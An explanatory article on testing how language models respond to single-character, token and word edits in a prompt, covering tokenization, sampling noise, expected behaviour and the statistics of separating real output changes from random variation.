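# Testing a language model on every single edit to its input, and predicting the edits left untested

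## What it means to test every single edit

A single-edit scan tests how much a language model's output depends on the exact wording of its input. The tester changes the prompt, which is the text a user gives to the model, in one place, runs the model and records the result. Then the tester goes back to the original prompt and changes it somewhere else. Each change is small, such as a wrong letter, a missing word or an extra colon. After enough rounds, the results show where in the prompt a small change alters the output and where it does not.

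One reason to want such a map is that people make typos, which lower the accuracy of even strong models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in ways meant to keep the right answer the same. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change, such as a typo or a stray space, lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 6.5 points on average and that of GPT-5 by about 9.3. Both models now have successors. The team also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may lose less accuracy in ordinary use.

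In the same results, a single change of wording altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, which should worry anyone who picks a model from a leaderboard. Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in right and wrong answers into the part due to differences in difficulty between questions and the part due to differences in wording. For some models, wording accounted for up to half of the variation. But they ran each wording only once, so that half includes the model's own randomness, and the true share may be lower.

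Benchmark averages measure how much wording matters across a whole set of questions, but testers sometimes need to know which word matters in a particular prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give the example of two requests for legal advice. The model's answer to one depends most on the alleged crime, as it should, while its answer to the other depends heavily on the person's name, which is irrelevant to the advice. An auditor would want to investigate the second result.

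### Tokens, temperature and the scored outcome

Language models work on chunks of text called tokens. A token is often a whole word with the space before it, and sometimes a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, using a fixed list of possible tokens called the vocabulary.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a vocabulary. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a large body of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times. In the string A B D C A B E C A B, the first merge produces AB and the next produces CAB. Common words end up as one token, while rare words remain split into several. According to *From Tokens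 To Agents* (2026), language models until recently could not count the letter r in "strawberry" because they processed tokens without direct access to the letters.

Vocabularies have grown. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. The arithmetic below uses a round figure of 100,000.

A small change to the text of a prompt can change the number of tokens in it. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence is one token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how". A tester who promises to make "one change" therefore has to say whether that means one character, one token or one word.

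The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. After the words "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words, "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling, and it can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

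Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides every score u by the temperature τ before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of a token is exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u/τ) over the whole vocabulary. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, all four words have probabilities near 0.25. Temperature 0 means, by convention, always taking the most probable token, which in principle gives the same text every time. At any higher temperature, two outputs can differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

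Comparing whole texts is awkward because two texts can differ in almost every position and still make the same recommendation, as in Rauba and colleagues' pair "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A scan needs a scored outcome, which is a rule that turns each output into a label or a number. For a request to write code, the label can be whether the code passes a set of tests. For a multiple-choice question, it can be whether the model picked the right letter. Jurafsky and Martin describe a sentiment task that doesn't need a full answer. The prompt is "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and the outcome is whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability as the next token.

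### Edits and the response grid

An edit is the substitution, deletion or insertion of one character, token or word in a prompt. An edit set is all the single edits that a given test counts as possible, and two testers can choose very different sets for the same prompt. A scan applies edits from the set one at a time, each to the original prompt. Edit distance, the usual measure of how far apart two strings are, uses the same three operations, so every edited prompt is at distance one from the original. A flip is an edit that changes the scored outcome, for example from "positive" to "negative" or from pass to fail.

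The results go into a response grid, a table with one row per position in the prompt and one column per kind of edit. Protein scientists use the same layout, with every amino acid substitution at every position, under the name "sequence–function map", as Fowler and Fields (2014), in *Deep mutational scanning*, describe. Here is a corner of a grid for the sentiment prompt, with made-up entries:

| Position | One letter changed | Word deleted | Similar word put in |
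|---|---|---|---|
| "like" | same | flip | same |
| "Jackie" | same | same | |
| "Chan" | same | | same |

The two empty cells are edits in the edit set that nobody has tested. In a real scan, most of the grid may be empty because the edit set is so large.

### How many edits there are

Take a prompt of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, and count every edit to one token.

- Substitutions: each of the n tokens can give way to any of the V − 1 others, which makes n(V − 1).
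- Deletions: there are up to n. When the same token stands twice in a row, removing either copy leaves the same prompt, so the number of distinct results can be lower.
- Insertions: a new token can go before the first token, after the last, or into any gap between, which makes n + 1 places and (n + 1)V insertions. This slightly overcounts, because putting a copy of a token before or after that token gives the same prompt.

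The three counts add up to (2n + 1)V. For n = 100 and V = 100,000, there are 9,999,900 substitutions, 100 deletions and 10,100,000 insertions, or about 20.1 million edited prompts in all. Only 100 of the insertions are duplicates. Testing every edit to this single prompt would take 233 days at one edited prompt per second. It would take more than six years with ten samples per edited prompt, to allow for randomness at a temperature above zero.

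Half of these edits are insertions, and a tester who thinks of an edit as "swapping a word" will forget them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that nine of ten dense models (models that use all their parameters on every token) were more sensitive to added tokens than to changes in existing ones. The comparison is narrow, because the changes affected only capitalization and the additions were symbols, such as a second colon after the first. It still gives some reason to include insertions in the edit set, or at least to say that they were left out.

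Counting by characters gives much smaller numbers. *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, an essay by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, counts the simple edits to a word of n letters: n deletions, n − 1 swaps of neighbouring letters, 26n replacements and 26(n + 1) insertions, or 54n + 25 in total. (Under the definition above, a swap would count as two substitutions.) For the misspelling "somthing" the formula gives 457, but only 442 of the resulting strings are distinct. Seven of the 15 duplicates arise because replacing any of the eight letters with itself gives back the original word. The other eight arise because inserting a copy of a letter before or after it gives the same string. These duplicates are harmless in a spelling corrector, but in a scan they inflate the number of edits a tester appears to have covered.

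A 500-character prompt has about 95,000 possible single-character substitutions, deletions and insertions, using the 95 printable characters of the basic English set. That is roughly one two-hundredth of the number of single-token edits, and a tester with enough time could run them all on a cheap model. But a character scan leaves out most replacements of one word by another.

### Every position, or every possible change

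"Every single edit was tested" can mean either that every position in the prompt received at least one edit or that every possible change was tried at every position. For substitutions in a 100-token prompt, the first requires 100 edits and the second nearly ten million.

The method of Rauba and colleagues supports the weaker claim. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of tokens with similar uses, and replaces the token with a few of its nearest neighbours. It then samples several outputs for the original prompt and for each changed one, measures how similar the two groups of outputs are, and averages over the neighbours. Every word in the prompt gets a score, and the important words are shaded dark. The method covers every position but tries only a handful of the 99,999 possible substitutes at each. A word is therefore pale if replacing it with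 close neighbours changed the output little, though a less similar replacement or a deletion could still change it.

This gap matters more when different edits at the same position have different effects. If a sensitive position reacts to any change, one or two edits will usually reveal it, and the weaker claim is nearly as good as the stronger one. If the outcome depends on the exact replacement, a scan with one edit per position will miss many flips. Only measurement can show which case applies to a given model and prompt.

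### The 1,800-edit example

A compromise is to test a fixed list of changes at every position. From here on, the example is a prompt of 100 tokens with 18 chosen edits per token, which gives 1,800 edits and a response grid of 100 rows and 18 columns. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) is the source of the number 18. It scanned coding prompts with six one-character changes, six three-character changes and six whole-token replacements for each token.

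At one prompt per second, testing 1,800 edits takes half an hour, or five hours with ten samples each. These edits number less than a ten-thousandth of the 20.1 million token edits, and some of them fall outside that larger set because a misspelled word often splits into several tokens. A tester who has run all 1,800 can therefore claim to have tested every edit only if the claim specifies the set of edits. The scan alone guarantees nothing about other edits to the same prompt.

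Suppose the tester runs the scan at a temperature above zero, and 40 of the 1,800 edited prompts get a different score from the original. Did the edits cause those differences, or would some of the scores have changed if the tester had simply rerun the original prompt? Now suppose the tester could run only 300 of the edits. How many tests are needed to justify a claim about all 1,800, and does that number depend on whether the claim is that no edit flips the outcome or that few do? Can the tester use the results so far, or the model's internals, to predict the remaining results accurately enough to skip measuring them?

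The methods for answering these questions come from robustness research on language models, statistics, software testing and protein science. Few scans of large models exist so far, partly because they are expensive. Sternfeld and colleagues gave the cost of generating and scoring many thousands of outputs per model as one reason for leaving out the largest models.

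## Which edits to include, and what the model should do with each

Before running the 1,800 edits, the tester has to produce them and decide how the model should respond to each. A misspelled word should usually leave the answer unchanged, but replacing "largest" with "smallest" should change it. Recording only whether the output changed is therefore not enough to judge whether the model responded well.

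### Ways to generate edits

The simplest edit replaces one character with another chosen at random. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, used random characters and two more realistic kinds of error: slips onto a neighbouring key, and misreadings by software that scans printed text, such as "m" for "rn". Random characters are easy to produce, but few users would type most of them, so keyboard slips are better for a tester who wants to weight edits by how often they occur.

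Even "keyboard typo" needs a definition. The typo generator in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) can change an "a" to q, w, s, z, x or a doubled "aa", but it never drops a letter or swaps two, so a scan that uses it doesn't test those errors.

Other methods replace whole tokens. Rauba and colleagues replaced tokens with their embedding neighbours, which do not always have similar meanings. For example, "maximum" and "minimum" can be close neighbours because they appear in much the same sentences.

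A masked language model, which is trained to fill a gap using the words on both sides of it, can also propose replacements. Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, used one to edit descriptions of programming tasks. Their aim was to test programs, not language models. Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests are thorough by altering the program on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. Hamidi and colleagues altered the description instead and had a language model write the program:

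1. They hide one token of the description at a time, skipping punctuation. "Function that takes an integer" gives five versions, each with one gap.
2. BERT, a masked language model, fills each gap, and the method uses a prediction that differs from the original word. This gives one edited description per token.
3. GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0.8, writes a program from each edited description.
4. The tests for the original problem run on each program.

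The first two steps generate a single-edit scan with one substitution per position. The edits read naturally because BERT picks words that fit the gap. For 29 Java problems, the method produced 2,357 programs, 91% of which compiled.

It is much less clear how many of the failures the edits caused. The study kept only problems for which GPT-3.5 also wrote at least five failing programs out of ten from the unedited description, so a failed test does not show that the edit caused the failure. The paper's counts of failing programs also disagree with its average failure rates, so neither reliably estimates how often changing one word alters a program.

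### One character can change several tokens

The tokenizer splits the text again after each edit, and changing one character can alter how it splits the whole surrounding word. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists how different tokenizers handle the same small errors. The Turkish word in the table means roughly "in the hour".

| Edit | Tokenizer | Tokens before | Tokens after |
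|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" to "doctro" | GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro |
| "doctor" to "doctro" | Llama 3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| "saatteki" to "saatdeki" | Llama 3.2 | sa, atte, ki | sa, at, deki |
| "saatteki" to "saatdeki" | Gemma 2 | sa, atte, ki | saat, de, ki |

The swap in "doctro" counts as two substitutions, and the Turkish error counts as one. In the last row, the misspelled word splits into more meaningful pieces than the correct one, because "saat" is Turkish for "hour".

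Tao and colleagues found that, across five families of tokenizers, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7. Their headline ratio of four to ten is larger because it compares corrupting a given share of a text's characters with corrupting the same share of its words, and a text has several characters for every word.

Changing more tokens does not necessarily have a bigger effect. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the same number of tokens, word edits shifted the model's internal representation of the text about three times as far as character edits.

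There is some evidence that the new split itself does harm. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) give an example from code, where adding a space after the full stop in ".factorial" makes no difference to the program. The space changes the tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial", and a model's translation of the program into another language went from wrong to right. In their main experiments, they make each such change everywhere in a program, so their flip rates do not describe single edits. But flips were more common where a change altered how a name splits. With added spaces, Llama 3 70B flipped on 11.9% of those programs, compared with 7.2% of programs whose names split as before.

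Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's effect more directly. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and tested them on simple questions such as "The capital of France is" and on versions that native speakers had altered by hand. On the English questions, keyboard errors reduced accuracy by an average of 18% of its original value, and other typos reduced it by 15%. One model used the tokenizer of ByT5, which works on single bytes, so a misspelling cannot change how it splits a word. Its accuracy fell by 19% and 17%, about as much as the others'. Spelling mistakes reduced its accuracy by 6%, against an average of 14%. With only 40 base questions, differences of a few points mean little, but typos evidently reduce accuracy even when the split cannot change.

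Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" led 6 of the 14 models to a wrong answer, although each word is a single token.

A tester can check which cause applies in a given prompt. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a control for this. The typo "youneg" turns the single token "young" into "you" and "neg", so the researchers also gave the model the correct word split into two tokens, "y" and "oung". If the typo changes the output and the split does not, the extra token alone cannot be the cause.

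Editing tokens directly brings a different problem, because one text can correspond to several token sequences (*Say Anything but This*, 2026). If a tester edits the tokens, converts them back to text and sends the text to a model, the tokenizer may split it differently. Different token edits can also produce the same text. For example, adding "s" after "token" and replacing "token" with "tokens" both give "tokens". The 20.1 million token edits of a 100-token prompt therefore produce fewer than 20.1 million distinct texts.

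For these reasons a result about character edits does not carry over to token edits.

### Expected behaviour

Expected behaviour is whether the model should keep its answer after an edit or change it in a stated way. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets this in advance for maths questions. One version of each question changes exactly one number, so the answer should change, and another is a paraphrase, so the answer should stay the same. A program picks the number, skipping years, fractions and ordinals such as "3rd", because changing these could make the question nonsensical. The rule is easy to apply and unambiguous, but it would mislabel a question if the program changed a number that plays no part in the calculation.

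The same kind of edit can call for the opposite response elsewhere in a prompt. One task in Hamidi and colleagues' study is to write a function that sorts the values at the even positions of a list and leaves the rest alone. The description includes a worked example, in which 5, 6, 3, 4 becomes 3, 6, 5, 4. BERT changed the 6 in the example's input to a 2. The example is now wrong, because its output contains a 6 that the input lacks, but the instructions are as clear as before and a careful programmer would write the same function. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that sorts the values from the even positions and puts them in the odd ones. The edit may have caused that mistake, or GPT-3.5 may have made it anyway.

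BERT also changed one "even" to "odd" in that description, and GPT-3.5 sorted the values at the odd positions. Hamidi and colleagues treat the edited task as the exact opposite of the original. But the first half of the edited sentence still requires the odd positions to stay unchanged, and the examples still show the values at even positions being sorted. A model would have had good reason to keep to the original task or point out the contradiction. Single edits often create this problem, because the rest of the prompt still fits the old wording.

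Deleting "not" usually reverses a sentence's meaning, but "Is Paris not the capital of France?" asks about the same fact with or without it. Where the meaning does reverse, there may be many right answers. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested models in which researchers had overwritten a stored fact, so that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux became English. The models completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", though the expected answer to the second is any language except English. Because these models had been altered, the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones, but it shows how a tester might write the rule.

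A single mistyped key can change the task, for example by turning "5 mg" into "5 kg". In a question about a dose, the best response is probably to ask whether the amount is correct.

A wrong label can make a good response count as a failure. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) includes negation and changed numbers in a set of "semantically aligned" edits, though it also describes negation as preserving little of the meaning. It reports that negation lowered performance by more than 50% in several cases. If a negation changed the task, a model that correctly followed the new wording would be marked wrong.

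### When models ignore a change of task

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested how models respond to edits that ought to matter. They took 50 programming problems from LeetCode and altered each description in up to ten steps. One series of edits swapped a pivotal word at each step, such as "max" for "min". Another replaced common words with obscure technical ones, and a third deleted 10% of the remaining tokens at each step. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three reasoning models from the same companies, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers ran the code from all 11,853 outputs against the tests for the original problems. They counted a pass as solving the old task and a failure as adapting to the edit.

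By this measure, only 54% of generations from the three non-reasoning models adapted to the swapped words when the prompt kept the original function name. A descriptive name can contradict the edit, and when the researchers replaced it with the neutral name "solved", the share rose to 66%. The paper's summary describes the reasoning models as less sensitive than the others, but for swapped words the difference was 1.6 points and not statistically significant.

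The 54% is a poor estimate of how often models react to a single flipped word. It counts broken code as adapted, because both fail the original tests, and the models failed around 8 to 15% of the problems before any edit. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited problems may still be compatible with the original tests, so the figure may also count some correct programs as failures to adapt. The edits also accumulate, so only the first step is certain to be a single edit. Pass rates fell as more words were swapped, which suggests that fewer than 54% adapted to the first swap.

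The deletion series removes about 65% of the prompt, not the 90% the paper reports, because deleting 10% of the remaining text ten times leaves 0.9¹⁰ of the original, or about 35%. Models still passed the original tests in 85% of cases after these deletions, but they also had the function name, and the pass rate dropped to 65% with the neutral name. Solving a well-known problem from a third of its description and a descriptive name is much less surprising than solving it from a tenth. The series also contains no single edits, since even its first step removes a tenth of the tokens.

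The obscure words show how disputable a label can be. One problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. Ismailov and Asanova replaced "characters" with "scalars", "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and "morphemes" in turn, so each version differs from the original by one word. All six models still split the text at the spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova regard as a failure to adapt. That seems harsh, because the number of runs between spaces is the same whatever the runs consist of, and a programmer who read "phonemes" would probably assume it was a slip and write the same code. Across all the problems, the first obscure word lowered the pass rate by 25 to 35 points, so models do not simply ignore such words.

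### Flip rates and labels

The flip rate can be misleading, because a model that gave the same answer to every prompt would have a rate of zero. Suppose that 60 of the 1,800 edits should change the answer and the other 1,740 should not. One model changes its answer, correctly, on 40 of the 60 and on no other edits. Another changes its answer on 40 harmless typos and on none of the 60. Both have a flip rate of 2.2%, but the first responds wrongly to 20 edits and the second to 100.

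A scan should therefore report flips separately for edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. When an edit should change the answer, the new answer must also be correct. Checking this for code requires writing a second set of tests for the edited task, to distinguish a program that solves the new problem from one that solves neither the new problem nor the original.

People who know the task should decide which edits belong in which group, though a language model is a convenient source of edits. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Claude Sonnet 4 was told to change exactly one word so that the new problem would not pass the old tests. The "phonemes" case suggests that the model did not always succeed, and it was also one of the models under test. Altıntaş and colleagues relied on native speakers to write altered questions that kept their meaning. Labelling should come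 before the scan, because a tester who has seen the outputs may be tempted to call every ignored edit harmless.

Labeling 1,800 edits by hand takes five hours at ten seconds each. A program can label typos that produce no real word as "keep the answer", except those in names, numbers and units, and people can then label the rest. If two people disagree about an edit, the tester can count it separately as unclear. Nobody can label 20.1 million token edits by hand, so at that scale a tester can count flips but usually cannot tell how many of them are errors.

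## Telling a real change from random variation

Suppose the original prompt passes its test 98% of the time. If the tester ran it 1,800 times without any edit, about 36 runs would fail. If the tester then runs each of 1,800 edited prompts once and 40 fail, those failures may all be random variation. The tester has to know how much the output varies when the prompt stays the same before attributing a failure to an edit.

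### Where the variation comes from

Above temperature 0, most of the variation comes from sampling. A tester can repeat the same random draws by fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator, but this does not help much in a scan. A run with a fixed seed is still a single draw, and an edited prompt that fails under one seed may pass under most others. A seed also controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, and the arithmetic inside the model can vary too.

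That second kind of variation remains at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

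The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot control. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, such routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Their output is also repeatable only within one type of graphics processor (GPU), according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

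Rounding changes a token only where the two best candidates are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's top next token at 32,640 positions when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), and at all of them the two best scores had been within 0.05 of each other. When they ran every text alone a second time as a control, nothing changed. One changed token can alter everything after it, so even a low rate can affect many answers. In their tests on maths problems, before they retrained the model to reduce the problem, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

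The amount of noise also depended on the length of the text. In one test, batching changed the gap between the two best scores at about 54% of positions in texts of 256 tokens, and at none in texts of 512. Edits in a scan that add or remove a token change the prompt's length, so a noise check on the original prompt alone may not apply to the edited ones.

Small errors have more chances to matter in long answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format bfloat16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 combinations, so the best and worst differed by at least 17 points. With 32-bit numbers, the accuracy did not vary.

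If a tester runs the model on one machine, at temperature 0 and with arithmetic done in a fixed order, any difference in the output comes from the edit. A change that depends on a near-tie between possible outputs may still disappear on other hardware. Testers who use a commercial service should treat the output as random, even at temperature 0.

### What to compare

The scoring rule affects how much variation the tester sees. Exact match counts harmless rewordings as changes, so a better rule for short answers counts equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same.

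For code, a test result is closer to what users care about. But it misses whatever the tests do not cover, so a program that has become slower or less secure may still pass. A single run also provides little information, since the code will usually still pass even if an edit lowers its chance of passing from 100% to 70%.

The log-probability of an answer, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, can show such a shift in one run without sampling. But many services do not provide probabilities, and the probability of a token such as "B" may be a poor predictor of the answer the model would write out. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked science questions with 12 differently worded instructions. When they scored Gemma 2 by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language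 model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artefact of scoring. This is convincing for average accuracy but less so for single prompts. When human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions from the study's six benchmarks, 27% of the questions had been answered correctly under some of the 12 wordings and incorrectly under others. Such changes can cancel out in an average, but a scan is meant to find them.

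Log-probabilities also contain noise, because rounding shifts the probabilities themselves, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) stresses. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another.

Open-ended outputs are commonly compared in meaning by turning each whole output into an embedding and taking the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The best-known weakness of this method is negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave them equal scores. This example is worse than average, since across many pairs of close paraphrases,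 the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases. In long texts, a "not" can have almost no effect on the similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two nearly identical sentences, each more than 40 words long, that still have a similarity of 0.98 when one is negated. An edit that changed a model's output from "take this drug" to "do not take this drug" could therefore look harmless.

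### Comparing two groups of outputs

Whatever the measure, the remedy for noise is to run each prompt several times and compare the two groups of outputs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, set this out as a general test that needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Sample k outputs from the original prompt and k from the edited one.
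2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original outputs. These k(k − 1)/2 numbers form the distribution P₀, which shows how much the model varies without any edit. Then compute the similarity of every original output to every edited one. These k² numbers form P₁. With k = 10, there are 45 numbers in P₀ and 100 in P₁.
3. Measure how far apart P₀ and P₁ are. The result is the effect size, ω.
4. Pool the 2k outputs, split them at random into two groups of k, and compute ω again. Repeat this B times. If c of the random splits give an ω at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B).

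The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect. The procedure shuffles the outputs rather than the similarities because each output contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent. Shuffling takes little compute because it requires no further runs of the model.

For step 3, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of the two distributions, it is

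ω = ½ Σ P₀(s) log(P₀(s)/M(s)) + ½ Σ P₁(s) log(P₁(s)/M(s)),

where the sums run over the similarity values s. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has a fixed upper limit. Small samples almost never give exactly zero, even when the edit does nothing, so ω is hard to interpret without the p-value.

Researchers tried the test on a medical question by adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of it. They expected four medical roles to make no difference and four other roles, such as comedian and child, to change the answers. GPT-4's answers changed significantly (p below 0.05) for none of the medical roles and two of the others. Gemma 2 9B's answers changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the others. In another experiment, none of the eight roles had a significant effect once the prompt reached 800 tokens, so the effect of a small edit to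 a long prompt may need more samples to detect.

### Scoring every word

In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba and colleagues apply the same idea to each word in turn. The method calls for embedding neighbours as replacements, but in the experiments GPT-4 supplied synonyms. The distance between the two groups of outputs is the energy distance:

E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an original output and an edited one, B the average distance between two original outputs, and C the average between two edited outputs. If A is 0.16 and both B and C are 0.10, then E is 0.12. If the edit does nothing, all three are about equal and E is near zero. The printed formula uses similarities, which would reverse the sign, but the code uses cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). A word's score is E averaged over its replacements and every place it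 occurs.

One case study uses a contract for developing AI software. "Agreement", "California" and "AI software" affected the model's answer most, while "product" and "governed" had little effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign that the model attends to the right terms. But each word is shaded by its effect relative to the other words, so some will be dark even if none matters much.

The other case is a patient with new heart failure. None of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which the paper presents as evidence of stability. This overstates the evidence, because the method averages p-values across replacements. If three replacements have p-values of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.43, which hides the one replacement that changed the answer. A scan should keep a separate result for each edit.

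The models also ranked the words very differently. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and at most 0.44 for any pair. The models may depend on different words, or the rankings may be mostly noise. Either way, a map made for one model may not apply to another.

### Testing 1,800 edits at once

A p-value below 0.05 is weak evidence in a scan. If none of the 1,800 edits had any effect, an average of up to 90 would still fall below 0.05 by chance. The tester therefore needs a stricter threshold.

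When each completion either passes or fails, Fisher's exact test gives the p-value for the difference between the original prompt and an edited one. For example, the original might pass all 10 of its runs and the edited prompt fail all 10. If the edit had no effect, the 10 passes would be equally likely to fall on any 10 of the 20 runs. There are 184,756 ways to choose those 10 runs, and only two of them put every pass with the same prompt. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/184,756, or about 0.000011.

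Rauba and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction by default. It divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For 1,800 edits the threshold is 0.000028, so only a complete reversal passes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the edits the tester reports. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/1,800, the second with 0.05 × 2/1,800, and so on. The last p-value that is no larger than its threshold marks the cut-off, and every edit up to that point counts as a discovery. An edit is thus easier to confirm when many others also have strong effects:

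| Passes after the edit (original: 10/10) | Two-sided p | Edits with p this small needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0/10 | 0.000011 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.00012 | 5 |
| 2/10 | 0.00071 | 26 |
| 3/10 | 0.0031 | 112 |
| 4/10 | 0.011 | 391 |
| 5/10 | 0.033 | 1,171 |

A complete reversal remains significant even if it is the only edit with a p-value that small. A fall to 1/10 remains significant only if at least five edits have p-values that small, and a fall to 5/10 is practically impossible to confirm.

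Ten completions of each prompt is also the smallest equal number at which a single complete reversal stays significant after correction for the number of edits tested. With five of each, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0079, and 286 edits would have to reverse the outcome completely for any of them to count as significant. Smaller effects need more completions. With 30 of each prompt, a fall from 30/30 to 15/30 is significant on its own, but the scan then takes about 54,000 completions, or 15 hours at one per second. Even then, an edit that truly halves the pass rate would be confirmed on its own only about 70% of the time.

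The improvement that takes the fewest extra completions is a larger baseline, because all 1,800 comparisons share the same original prompt. If the original passes all of 200 runs and an edited prompt passes only 6 out of 10, the p-value is about 0.000003, small enough to survive correction for 1,800 comparisons on its own. With ten baseline runs, all passing, the same result has a p-value of 0.087. The extra 190 runs add about 1% to the total number of completions. They also make a misleading baseline less likely. A prompt with a true pass rate of 90% passes ten times in a row about a third of the time, and every edit then looks slightly harmful by comparison.

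The gain is smaller if the original sometimes fails. If the original passes 190 of 200 runs, an edit that passes 6 of 10 has a p-value of about 0.002, and it counts as significant only if at least 76 edits have results that extreme. The tester should also spread the baseline runs through the whole scan, because server load can change between morning and evening.

The tester can also use fewer completions by running every edit once and then retesting only the 40 that failed, with ten fresh completions for each and ten for the original. The correction now covers 40 tests, so a fall from 10/10 to 2/10 remains significant on its own. This takes 2,210 completions, compared with 18,010 for running everything ten times. However, an edit that causes failure half the time has a 50% chance of passing the first round and not being retested.

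### Real changes that do not matter

A statistically significant change may still be harmless. Nearly every edit shifts the model's probabilities a little, and with enough completions even a tiny shift becomes significant. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with three other embedding models, all four medical roles had significant effects (p below 0.01), but the effect sizes were only 0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for the "child" role. Telling a model to act as a doctor apparently changes its answers, but hardly enough to cause concern.

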